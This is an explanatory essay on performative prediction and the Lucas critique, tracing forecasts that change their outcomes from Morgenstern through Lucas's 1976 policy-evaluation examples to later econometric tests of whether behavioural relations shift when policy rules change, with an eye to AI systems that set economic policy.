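# Performative prediction and the Lucas critique for AI systems that steer economies

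## What happens to a forecast when people act on it?

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. Machine-learning researchers named the subject in 2020, but economists had argued over it since the 1920s. In 1976 Robert Lucas turned it into a warning, known as the Lucas critique, about the models governments use to choose policy. Both bodies of work bear on the newer question of what happens when an AI system trained on people's past behaviour starts to set their taxes, their interest rates or what they see on a screen.

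*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes the simplest case, a car navigation service at the end of a big concert. An accident has partly blocked the main road, and a small country road looks faster. The service tells everyone leaving that the small road is the quickest way home, and so many of them take it that it fills up and is no longer the quickest. The forecast was right about the traffic at the time, but it failed because drivers believed it and acted on it.

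A storm takes the same path whether or not anyone has forecast it. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, the economist Ludwig von Mises contrasts natural events, which people's expectations don't affect, with human affairs, where a forecast can lead people to prevent what it predicts. The distinction is slightly less sharp over decades, because climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather, as Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

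The navigation forecast is self-defeating, meaning that publishing it makes it less true. Publishing or using a self-fulfilling forecast makes it more true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The site then displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. Similarly, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, and the heavier payments make default more likely. Crop price forecasts tend to be self-defeating, because farmers who expect a high price plant more and the extra supply brings the price down.

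### Some terms from economics

A *controller* is a person, institution or AI system that repeatedly sets a policy to move an economy or a population towards a goal, such as a central bank setting a country's interest rates. A *policy rule* specifies what the controller does in each situation, for example "Raise the interest rate by a point and a half whenever inflation goes up by a point." A single rate rise in March would be an action rather than a policy rule.

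*Expectations* are people's beliefs about the future, and they matter because people act on them now. For example, a worker who expects prices to rise by 5% this year asks for a raise to match. Economists therefore need to explain where these beliefs come from. A standard explanation is *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's forecasts match the true probabilities produced by the economy, including its policy rule. People can still be wrong on any given day, but they are not wrong in the same direction year after year. QuantEcon's *Expectations and Behavior*, a chapter by Thomas Sargent, describes this as a loop in which people act on their beliefs about how the economy moves, and their actions determine how it actually moves. In equilibrium, their beliefs match reality.

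Sargent concedes that solving for such an equilibrium does not explain how people come to hold the right beliefs. The assumption also fits real forecasters badly. According to the essay *Why the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Does Not Characterize Rational Expectations*, professional forecasters' errors in surveys are biased and correlate with available information.

The *Phillips curve* is the relation between unemployment and inflation, the rate at which prices in general rise. The two have often moved in opposite directions, so it can look as if a central bank could raise employment by allowing more inflation. The curve's slope, b, measures how much one changes with the other. One question behind Lucas's 1976 paper was whether b stays the same once a central bank tries to do this.

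### Morgenstern's argument

Economic forecasters in the 1920s were confident in their young field. A crisis in 1907 had led to many forecasting services in the United States, and the "Harvard barometer" of 1919 inspired institutes across Europe, Australia and South America (Lenel, Köster and Fritsche, *Futures Past*, 2020). Forecasters borrowed their language from meteorology. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who spent time at Harvard, thought that social events differed from natural ones in a way that made economic forecasting unworkable, and he published a book arguing this in 1928.

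Morgenstern's main argument is that when a forecast has authority and reach, people with money at stake respond by buying, selling or hiring differently. Their response changes the economy, so the forecast no longer fits it. The forecaster could try to allow for the reaction and publish a corrected figure, but the public would react to that figure too. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other will do. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to the end of the line, Holmes should get off early, unless Moriarty has thought of that too. Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014) quotes Morgenstern as saying that the situation is "greatly aggravated" with more than two people.

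Morgenstern also objected that economic samples were too small, and the cases in them too unlike one another, to support statistical induction. *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), a blog post, lists this among his grounds. This objection applies even if nobody reads the forecast, and the reply that came a generation later did not refute it.

### The answer of 1954

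That reply came from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately from Herbert Simon. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps to himself and which therefore change nothing, from public ones, which people can act on. Working on market prices, they then asked when a public prediction could come true despite the reaction to it. Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may flock to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the trailing one (an underdog effect).

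In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's notation, y is the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ŷ is the published forecast. A response function R gives the outcome that each forecast brings about:

y = R(ŷ)

A forecast ŷ comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ, which makes ŷ a fixed point of R. At least one fixed point exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

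A forecast is correct when the gap R(ŷ) − ŷ is zero. Because outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the gap is at least zero at ŷ = 0, where it equals R(0), and at most zero at ŷ = 1, where it equals R(1) − 1. The gap is continuous, so it must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that a correct forecast exists.

Back on the country road, let y be the share of the road's capacity in use, and suppose that

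R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ

If the service announces an empty road, the road ends up 80% full. If it announces a full road, most drivers stay away and the road ends up 30% full. Announcing 80% produces 40%, which looks like Morgenstern's trap, but the service can avoid it by solving ŷ = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ, which gives ŷ ≈ 0.53. When it announces 53%, the road ends up about 53% full. The drivers still react to the announcement, but the forecast accounts for their reaction.

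This refutes the claim that a published forecast *must* fail. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the serious difficulties of social prediction were those of private prediction, which requires knowing how the economy works. Morgenstern's second complaint was similar.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof relies on continuity. Suppose the navigation app colours the road red whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more, and drivers look only at the colour. Any forecast below 0.5 fills the road to 0.8, and any forecast of 0.5 or more leaves it at 0.3, so no forecast comes true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question of whether a correct forecast exists to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of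 data.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster in the 1954 model needs to know R completely, including how much people believe the forecast. If half the drivers in the first example ignore the app, so that R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.25ŷ, the correct announcement is 0.64 instead of 0.53.

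Trial and error might find the right forecast without such knowledge. The service could announce each night whatever it measured the night before. Under the original R, starting from 0.8, the announcements are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, and each error is half the size of the last. If drivers react twice as strongly, with R(ŷ) = 1 − ŷ, the announcements alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, although announcing 0.5 would have been right from the start.

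Perdomo answered the search problem in 2025 with a more powerful method, proving that a forecaster can learn suitable predictions efficiently from data without knowing R in advance or assuming it is continuous. The result holds when outcomes stay within a bounded range and the forecast affects only the outcome, not the other facts about a person used to make the prediction. The resulting predictor is randomised, drawing its forecast from a set of possible values. In the simplest version of the guarantee, forecasts match outcomes on average, with an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. In stronger versions, forecasts also match outcomes on average within many subgroups.

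Forecasts that match outcomes on average can still be of little use, though. On the road with the red warning, suppose a service announces 0.49 on about 39% of nights and 0.50 on the others. Its average forecast and the average outcome will both be 0.50, but it will be wrong by at least 0.2 every night. Perdomo's own example is more damaging, because his forecasts pass every possible test of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

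A forecast may come true exactly and still lead to a bad outcome. Consider a bank run, where y is the share of depositors who withdraw their money and people withdraw if they think others will. Let R(ŷ) = 3ŷ² − 2ŷ³ be the share who withdraw when the forecast is ŷ. R has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, so an announcement that nobody will withdraw comes true, and so does an announcement that everybody will. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but the bank survives only under the first.

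Palacio-Vera ties the difference to how people respond to one another. He calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers" if they do the same, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, a public forecast can be correct even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe it, provided the group has enough hermits and people revise their expectations after each mistake. Among trackers, the outcome depends on the forecast's credibility. If people fully believe a forecast, it can come true even when the private analysis behind it was wrong.

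### Drift and Goodhart's law

Forecasts about people also fail for reasons unrelated to their publication. A model of loan defaults fitted in good years will do badly in a recession because borrowers have lost their jobs, and it would do just as badly if no one had used it. Machine-learning researchers call this drift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate it from performativity by restricting their framework to changes caused by using the model.

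The separation is clear in theory but can be very hard to make in an actual market. On Sunday 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small American firm, published a memo written as if from June 2028, in which AI had pushed US unemployment to 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index had fallen 38% from its peak. Bianet's *Citrini’nin 2028 senaryosu* reported that the firm labelled it a scenario, not a prediction. On the Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%, and *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the memo directly contributed to the fall. Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* reported that Shah, who co-wrote the memo, said the reaction was larger than expected. But Pablo Piovano argued in FXStreet's *The Citrini report* that investors had crowded into AI shares and needed only a credible bad story to start selling. The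 episode is decent evidence that a published story about the future can move prices in the direction it describes, but it is poor evidence of how far, because nobody can observe the same Monday without the memo.

Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure", is a closer relative. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model predicting students' success counts the books in the home. The number of books then becomes a weaker sign of a studious household. This is a performative effect, since the model's use changed the data, but it depends on somebody having a reason to manipulate the measure. The concertgoers had no such reason, since they only wanted to get home, but the forecast still failed. The borrower who defaults because the bank raised the interest rate isn't manipulating a measure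 either.

### From forecasting to control

Some predictions are meant to change the outcome they predict. For example, some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. If one of those pupils doesn't graduate, the forecast was accurate but the effort to help failed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, in which a model gets better at predicting people as they are, from *steering*, in which it changes them.

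A controller's output is itself the policy, such as an interest rate, so unlike a forecast it cannot be true or false. Choosing a policy well requires predicting how people would respond to each possible rule, including untried ones, and their response depends on what they expect the controller to do later. Sargent's chapter illustrates this with a small model in which the government multiplies the money supply M by a factor μ every period, and households decide how much money to hold based on the prices they expect. In the equilibrium without a speculative bubble, the price level is M/(w₁ − μw₂), where w₁ and w₂ stand for the households' resources now and in the next period. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the price level is M when the money supply is constant (μ = 1) and 2M when it grows by half each period (μ = 1.5). Today's money supply is the same in both cases, and prices are twice as high in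 the second only because households know the money supply will keep growing.

A controller that works through announcements faces the same dependence. Suppose the city wants the country road 70% full, to reduce traffic on the main route. Under R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ, it can achieve this by having the app announce 20%. The announcement is false, but it works on the first night. Drivers who keep finding the road much fuller than announced will stop trusting the app, and then 0.8 − 0.5ŷ will no longer describe what they do.

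## What did Lucas show about models used to choose policy?

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that governments made the same mistake as the city with its traffic app when they used statistical models to choose policy for whole economies.

The dispute behind the paper was about whether permanently higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that it would not, because workers would come to expect the inflation. The large statistical models of the time implied that it would. Economists who used these models to test the Friedman–Phelps idea, including Lucas, kept rejecting it. In a 2011 panel discussion, whose transcript appears in Hoover and Young (2013), *Rational Expectations*, Lucas recalled that his own model with Leonard Rapping contained a lasting trade-off, although Friedman's argument seemed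 right to them both. He resolved this conflict by arguing that the tests could not answer the question.

### How economists compared policies

Economists described the economy in period t by a list of quantities y(t), such as output, prices and unemployment. A second list, x(t), held whatever came from outside the model, including the government's choices of taxes, spending and money supply. The model then gave the next period's economy:

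y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), φ, e(t))

Here e(t) stands for random shocks, and φ is a set of fixed numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. Economists chose the form of F in advance and estimated φ from past data.

They compared policies by running the model along several possible future paths for x, with the same φ each time. For example, they drew a "long-run Phillips curve" by plotting the average inflation and unemployment that the model produced under a range of hypothetical policies.

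The comparison is meaningful only if the parameters in φ are *policy-invariant*, or structural, meaning that they stay the same when the policy rule changes. Lucas argued that most of them were not policy-invariant.

### The argument

The equations in F describe what people do, such as how much households spend or firms invest. The numbers in φ therefore summarise people's decision rules.

Those decision rules depend on what people expect. A household deciding how much of a bonus to spend needs some idea of whether another will come next year. Lucas pointed out that economists cannot work out the best decision for someone whose future income and prices follow an "arbitrary" path, so they have to assume that the person has some view of the future before they can derive F.

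People's expectations depend in turn on the policy rule. If the government starts paying the bonus every year, households will eventually expect it.

A new policy rule therefore changes expectations, which change decisions, which change φ. If economists change x and hold φ fixed, they are simulating people who live under the new policy but still expect the old one. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* makes the same criticism of standard practice, which let policy rules change without letting expectations respond.

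Lucas's general argument only requires expectations to respond to policy in some systematic way. This is the easiest part to doubt, since many people pay little attention to policy. But defending the standard method requires a much stronger assumption, that people's beliefs about policy stay the same whatever the policy is. Lucas assumed rational expectations in his examples, which would make the link from policy to expectations exact. He denied crediting people with "unnatural powers" of seeing through a new policy at once.

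The argument does not establish how far φ moves, and it is consistent with a shift too small to matter. But Lucas worked through three cases, on consumption, investment and inflation, and in each the standard method goes badly wrong.

### A permanent rise in income

The consumption example builds on Friedman's theory that households spend a fixed share, k, of their *permanent income*, the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the income they expect. They therefore have to forecast their future income to decide how much to spend.

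John Muth had worked out in 1960 when a simple forecasting method is the best one available. Suppose that income has a lasting part, which drifts at random, and a passing part, such as overtime pay, which tells the household nothing about next year. The best forecast is then a weighted average of past incomes in which each year counts λ times as much as the year after it, where λ is between 0 and 1. Writing m(t) for income and β for the value today of a dollar next year, consumption is, apart from random variation,

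c(t) = k(1 − β)m(t) + kβ(1 − λ)[m(t) + λm(t−1) + λ²m(t−2) + …]

An economist who observed such a household for many years would find that this formula fits well. Lucas noted that it would fit equally well if the economist had found it by trial and error.

Now suppose the government announces that it will pay the household an extra $1,000 a year forever. The household knows that the money is permanent, so it raises its spending by k × $1,000 immediately. The formula treats the payment like any other rise in income, which might not last. It predicts that in the nth year of payments spending will be higher by only

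k × $1,000 × (1 − βλⁿ)

Suppose k = 0.9, β = 0.95 and λ = 0.7. Spending rises by $900 in the first year and stays at that level, but the formula predicts a rise of about $300 in the first year, $760 by the fifth and $880 by the tenth.

The prediction eventually becomes accurate when the payment is constant, but Lucas showed that it can stay wrong in the long run when the payment grows. If the $1,000 grows by 3% a year, the household starts spending in anticipation of the larger payments to come. With the same values, the formula's prediction eventually reaches about 40% of the true increase in spending and never exceeds that share.

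The policy could also be a random payment that averages zero, with a rebate in some years and a surcharge in others. This makes the passing part of income noisier, so the household should give its latest income less weight in its forecast. If the payments quadruple the variance of the passing part, that weight falls from 30% to about 16%. The old formula still predicts average spending correctly, but it overestimates the response to each payment.

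All of this assumes that the household understands the policy. Lucas accepted that governments can fool people for a while. But then economists don't know what people expect, and they have no reason to think the old formula will be right either.

### A tax credit that comes and goes

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. Governments have used it to fight recessions, and for that it has to be temporary, so that firms buy now instead of later. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such tax changes in work that Lucas considered the best of its kind, but their method treated every change as permanent.

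Lucas compared this with a credit that firms know will come and go. He took from Hall and Jorgenson a cost of capital of 0.14 a year and a depreciation rate of 0.15. For a machine priced at $100,000, tying up the money costs 14% a year, and 85% of the machine is left after a year. Using the machine for a year costs the price paid, plus the 14%, minus the value of what is left. Without any credit, that is $100,000 + $14,000 − $85,000, or $29,000.

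With a 10% credit, the firm pays $90,000 for a $100,000 machine. If the credit is permanent, the machine's secondhand value also falls by 10%, because next year's buyers can get new machines at the lower price. If the credit is about to end, the firm gets the discount on a machine that will soon be worth full price.

| What firms expect | Cost in a year without the credit | Cost in a year with it | Fall in cost | Compared with a permanent credit |
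|---|---|---|---|---|
| The credit is permanent once introduced | $29,000 | $26,100 | $2,900 | 1 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30,700 | $17,600 | $13,100 | 4.5 times |
| On and off in alternate years | $37,500 | $17,600 | $19,900 | about 7 times |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so the last column also compares the effects on investment. A frequent but temporary credit has about seven times the effect that the standard method predicts, and with the more realistic pattern of one year in six, it has about 4.5 times the predicted effect. The table leaves out a tax on profits because it would scale every fall in cost equally.

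These ratios measure how much investment jumps when the credit switches on in a country where firms are used to it coming and going. Part of the jump is a recovery from the years without the credit, when firms put off buying because a machine bought today will lose value if the credit returns. The cost is $29,000 in a country that never has a credit and $17,600 here in a year with one, a difference about four times the effect of a permanent credit. The ratios also assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas thought more realistic delays would probably make the 4.5 somewhat smaller. He still concluded the credit's potential stimulus might be several times what Hall and Jorgenson had estimated.

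Lucas didn't offer a corrected figure for the effect of the 1962 American investment tax credit, which others had studied. He would have needed to know what rule firms believed the government was following, and the policy was so new that firms may not have had a clear idea themselves.

In this example, the standard method makes the policy look much weaker than it is, even though people often take the critique as an argument that government policy doesn't work.

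### Why the Phillips curve moves

In the inflation example, sellers can't tell whether prices are rising everywhere or only in their own market. A seller gains by producing more only if the price of their own product has risen relative to other prices.

Lucas wrote the price in one market as p = P + z, with prices in logarithms so that small differences are roughly percentages. P is the general price level, which varies with variance σ² around the value sellers expect, P̄. The market-specific part, z, has variance τ². The seller sees only p. If P and z are normally distributed, the seller's best guess is that a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the surprise, p − P̄, comes from their own market.

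Suppose that sellers raise output by s percent for each percent by which they think their relative price has risen. Averaged over many markets, the z terms cancel out, leaving

output − normal output = b(P − P̄), where b = s × τ²/(σ² + τ²)

This is a Phillips curve with output in place of unemployment, and b is its slope. With s = 1 and τ² = 1, the slope is 1/2 if the variance of general prices, σ², is 1, and 1/10 if σ² is 9. A seller whose price is 4% higher than expected acts as if the real gain were 2% in the first case and 0.4% in the second. A government that tries to use the curve by producing erratic bursts of inflation will therefore flatten it.

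Lucas expected s to be fairly stable, since it depends on technology and on people's willingness to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for τ² to change with the government's management of demand, so both could reasonably count as policy-invariant. But b also depends on σ², which the government's behaviour affects.

The curve's position depends on policy too. If inflation averages π and people know it, they expect this year's price level to be last year's plus π, and the equation becomes

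output − normal output = b(inflation − π)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for many years. The data will fit the line 0.5 × inflation − 1, so years with 4% inflation will have output about 1% above normal. A government relying on this line might hold inflation at 4% to keep output there, but once people expected 4%, the line would become 0.5 × inflation − 2 and output would return to normal.

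This also explains why the tests had kept rejecting Friedman and Phelps's hypothesis. Suppose a fraction ρ of each year's inflation carries over into the next. The equation that fits the data will then have a coefficient of b on this year's inflation and −bρ on last year's. Economists measured the long-run trade-off by adding these coefficients, which gives b(1 − ρ). If b is 0.5 and ρ is 0.6, the sum is 0.2, which looks like a lasting gain in output from higher inflation, even though Lucas had built this economy so that no such gain exists.

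In Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), the economist David Glasner objects that this example is narrow and that one example can't prove a general rule. Because the model has only one good, only mistakes about the general price level can make output go wrong. The model also leaves out demand, so it can't show whether sellers who earn more in one market then spend more in another. Glasner suspects, without having worked it out, that output could depend on the price level in a model with such links.

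That is a good objection to treating the example as proof that inflation never has lasting effects on output, but it weakens the critique much less. Economists assumed that a curve that fits the data well is safe to use for policy. A single economy in which the curve fits and the advice is wrong is enough to refute that assumption.

### Good forecasts and bad advice

Lucas thought the big econometric models forecast well and would get better. He objected to using them to guide policy, as Johnson (2024) stresses in *Expecting Robert Lucas*, a history based partly on Lucas's letters.

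This position would be odd if φ were fixed, because a model with the right F, accurate estimates of φ and only small shocks would then be reliable for both purposes. But Lucas noticed that forecasters didn't behave as if φ were fixed. They rarely used the available data from 1929 to 1946, although a fixed φ would make extra data valuable, especially data from extreme years. They also kept re-estimating their equations. When a model had predicted too high for several periods in a row, they lowered the equation's constant by the average error. This habit helped explain why the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, one of the leading models of the time, were better than those from its published equations.

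These are sensible things for a forecaster to do, but they remove the forecast errors that might have alerted the government to a problem with the model. In the inflation example, when the government moves from 2% to 4% inflation, the fitted line, 0.5 × inflation − 1, starts to predict output one percentage point too high. The forecaster changes the constant from −1 to −2 and the forecasts are right again. But the slope is still 0.5, so the model wrongly implies that going from 4% to 6% would raise output by another 1%.

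Lucas compared forecasters' habits to a method that Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had recently proposed, in which φ takes a small random step every period. Such a model can forecast the next quarter well because φ doesn't move far in that time. Over a long simulation the steps add up, and the uncertainty about φ grows without limit. A model can therefore make accurate short-term forecasts and still be useless for predicting what a policy will do in the long run. Part of the drift also comes from people adapting to policy, so it isn't random. Glasner similarly writes in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (Uneasy Money, 2015) that the models could forecast reliably only insofar as policy was not changing.

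Lucas argued that his critique matters even to a government that only cares about the next few quarters, because φ sometimes jumps at once. If people know that an income tax surcharge is temporary, they cut their spending by less than the tax takes, so they immediately spend a larger share of what is left. When φ changes more slowly, the harm still comes eventually. For example, Phillips curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift that followed.

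A model's good forecasting record under one policy rule therefore gives any controller weak evidence about how people would respond to a different rule.

### What could still be evaluated

Lucas thought that economists could still compare policy rules. He replaced the arbitrary path of x with a rule,

x(t) = G(y(t), γ, η(t))

where γ stands for the numbers that define the rule and η(t) for random disturbances to it. The behavioural numbers φ then become a function of the rule, φ(γ), and the economist's task is to estimate that function. The tax credit example does this on a small scale. Once firms know how often the credit comes and how long it lasts, an economist can calculate how they will respond to it.

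This only works if the rule is fixed, fairly simple and known to the people who live under it. If policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions, people will learn about it slowly and may see little more than extra noise. Lucas thought that no existing or conceivable economic model could then predict their response. He concluded that governments that want to predict how citizens will respond have to take them "into their confidence."

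Johnson explains this using Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can put probabilities on what may happen, and uncertainty, where they can't. A tax credit that appears in one year out of six is a risk, and a firm can plan for it. If officials grant the credit whenever they feel like it, neither the firm nor an economist trying to predict the firm's behavior can put a probability on it. Central bankers of the period commonly believed it was useful to keep markets guessing. On Lucas's view, that practice would have made the markets' response harder to predict.

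Lucas argued that rules are the only policies economists can evaluate scientifically. He saw no theoretical reason why a capable group of people using their own judgement couldn't do better than any rule, but he concluded that nobody could establish this from data.

Lucas's proposal offers less than it first appears to, because the function φ(γ) is hard to estimate for a rule that no government has tried. Economists responded by building models from people's motives. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott soon found a separate problem, that a government may not stick to its rule.

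### Who had said it before

In a 1973 letter that Johnson quotes, Lucas wrote that the implications of rational expectations for econometric work were "much more revolutionary than is generally appreciated." But he also wrote that little in the essay was new, since most of it was already implicit in Friedman, Muth and Knight, and that the main founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. In a footnote, he cited discussions by Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen. The Tinbergen citation is a little surprising, because Lucas had taken the name of the framework he was attacking, "the theory of economic policy", from him.

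Lucas drew most clearly on Muth (1961), whose *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* introduced rational expectations as a hypothesis about firms. The hypothesis implies that expectations depend on the structure of the whole system, and Muth noted that economists often need to predict how expectations would change if that structure changed. Grunberg and Modigliani had studied public predictions, and Muth concluded that if firms already expect what the theory predicts, publishing the prediction will have little effect unless it contains inside information.

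Muth's main target was a textbook model in which farmers plant too much after every year of high prices, cause a glut, and never learn. On the panel in Hoover and Young, Lucas said Muth's criticism convinced few economists that the idea was important, because nobody took the farm model seriously. People noticed when he, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace applied the same principle to models that governments were using.

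Economists also often trace the critique to two Norwegians, Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo. In a 1938 memorandum, which Hendry and Morgan (1995) reprinted as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, Frisch assessed Tinbergen's statistical study of business cycles for the League of Nations. He called the study perhaps the most important advance in the field for years, but complained that Tinbergen more or less assumed that relations found by fitting curves to data were the same kind as those in economic theory. The fitted relations might lack what Frisch called *autonomy*. A contributor to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* defines an autonomous feature as one that "remains invariant when other things change."

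Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, adopted the term "autonomy" and explained it with a car. Someone testing a car on a flat, dry road could find a very accurate relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the car's top speed. The relation would be good enough for driving at a chosen speed on that road, but it would not explain how the engine works, and it could fail as soon as any part of the car changed. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are much more autonomous because each describes one part of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

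Haavelmo's warning covers any change in the car, including ordinary wear. Lucas focused on one cause of change, people's expectations, and showed that the policy itself changes them. In the car analogy, the engine would change because of how the driver used the accelerator.

Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relation is autonomous if it would survive a wide range of possible changes, but how long it actually lasts depends on which changes occur. A fragile relation can last for decades if nothing disturbs it. According to Sergi, Keynesian economists replied to Lucas in a similar way, arguing that the parameters of their models had in fact stayed stable through the 1970s.

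## How far do economic relationships really shift when policy changes?

Lucas's argument didn't establish how large the shifts are. The Keynesian modellers treated their size as an empirical question when they replied that their parameters had stayed stable.

The dispute over the Lucas critique was partly about how to explain the 1970s. US inflation reached 12% in 1974 and more than 14% in 1980, unemployment hit 9% in 1975, and the old Phillips curve no longer seemed to fit the data. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, read Lucas's paper both as a rule for building models and as an explanation of this episode. The modellers he had targeted resisted both the rule and the explanation. Lawrence Klein, co-builder of one of the models Lucas named, agreed that economists needed to know more about expectations, but he wanted to study how people actually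 form them instead of assuming rational expectations. Keynesians also doubted that policy changes had altered people's behaviour enough to produce high inflation and high unemployment together. The obvious rival explanation was the jump in oil and food prices, which can raise inflation and reduce employment whatever people expect of their government.

In 2015 the French Treasury was still using an older kind of model that was open to Lucas's objection, alongside one of the kind that economists developed in response to that objection.

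### Looking for breaks

To test the critique, economists take a date when the policy rule changed and check whether other equations changed with it. They usually use the Chow test, which involves fitting an equation to the years before the date, to the years after it, and to the whole period. If people behaved the same way throughout, one set of coefficients should fit the whole period almost as well as two separate sets. If it fits much worse, that is evidence of a break.

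A stricter version tests for *super-exogeneity*. A policy variable, such as the interest rate, is super-exogenous for an equation if the equation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates the policy variable changes. The economist must first show that the policy rule changed, and then check whether the equation for, say, consumer spending changed too. If only the policy rule changed, the problem Lucas described did not visibly arise in that case. That result is weak evidence about future changes, though. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) quotes Engle, Hendry and Richard, who wrote in 1983 that super-exogeneity for all possible changes "must remain a conjecture until refuted."

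The tests often found no break in equations that predict output and inflation from their own past values. This is puzzling because US monetary policy had changed in what looks like exactly the way Lucas had in mind. John Taylor estimated that from 1960 to 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its interest rate by 0.81 points for each point of inflation, and from 1987 to 1997 by 1.53 points. In the first period the rate rose by less than inflation, so borrowing became cheaper in real terms as inflation rose.

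Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain this with an artificial economy in which the critique holds by construction. People in it look ahead, know the central bank's rule, and notice at once when it changes. He simulated 120 quarters under an early rule and 120 under a later one, using three pairs of rules that economists had estimated for the United States. In each case, he fitted the standard backward-looking equations to 5,000 samples and applied the Chow test to each sample.

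A Chow test at the usual setting detects a break in 5% of samples even when nothing has changed. In Rudebusch's samples, where something had changed, it typically detected a break in 6%, and at most 16%. The rate rose as high as 45% when he roughly doubled the response of spending to interest rates, which he considered a fairly extreme assumption.

A fitted coefficient can remain stable because policy changed little or because the coefficient depends only weakly on policy. Rudebusch illustrated the second reason with a simpler model, in which he made the central bank respond much more strongly to both inflation and output. The share of the output gap that carries over from one period to the next fell from 0.92 to 0.88 when people were modestly forward-looking, and from 0.65 to 0.37 when they were extremely forward-looking.

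### What a weak test can show

The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 50% chance that the critique matters in some country. If a test with 9% power and a 5% false alarm rate finds no break, the economist should lower that probability only to 49%. If the test had 90% power, the same result should lower it to about 10%. Finding a break with the 9% power test should raise the probability only to 64%.

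*Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) found that the main problem with the super-exogeneity test was its low power. Lindé also built an artificial economy, confirmed that the critique was quantitatively important in it, and found that the test could not detect this in small samples. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model reproduced the ups and downs of real economies poorly and described policy in terms of the money supply instead of interest rates. Even if the model exaggerates the critique, Lindé's result still counts against the test, because the test missed an effect he knew was large.

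Rudebusch thought low power was unlikely to explain his result, because similar tests detect breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule and in some models that economists designed to be immune to the Lucas critique, including one that Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) examined. This is a weak defence, because a test can detect a large break in one equation and miss a smaller one in another. His better argument is that the coefficients moved little when he averaged them over all 5,000 samples, and averages over that many samples don't depend on the power of any test.

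Even so, it is debatable whether the relationships shift only a "little". In one of Rudebusch's cases, the sum of the coefficients on past inflation falls from 0.90 under one policy rule to 0.73 under another. With output held fixed, a one-point shock to inflation then adds a total of 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 points of inflation over the following quarters under the first rule, and 1/(1 − 0.73) = 3.7 points under the second. That difference would matter to a central bank. But when Rudebusch simulated the whole economy, with output and interest rates free to respond, the differences between rules were small.

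Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, identified a fault in how the Chow test detects breaks in an equation's coefficients. The test assumes that the equation's random errors are equally large before and after a policy change, but the change alters their size as well as the coefficients. In the paper's artificial economy, the typical error in the inflation equation falls by more than half when the central bank goes from raising its rate by 0.4 points for each point of inflation to raising it by 1.5 points. Lubik and Surico corrected the test for the change in error size and compared how often the original and corrected versions detected the break.

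| Artificial economy | Test | Breaks detected in output equation | Breaks detected in inflation equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch, main cases | Standard | 6–16% | 4–13% |
| Rudebusch, spending responds more to interest rates | Standard | 7–45% | 4–9% |
| Lubik and Surico, large policy change | Standard | 3% | 9% |
| Lubik and Surico, large policy change | Corrected | 17% | 45% |
| Lubik and Surico, large change, about twice the data | Corrected | 12% | 78% |
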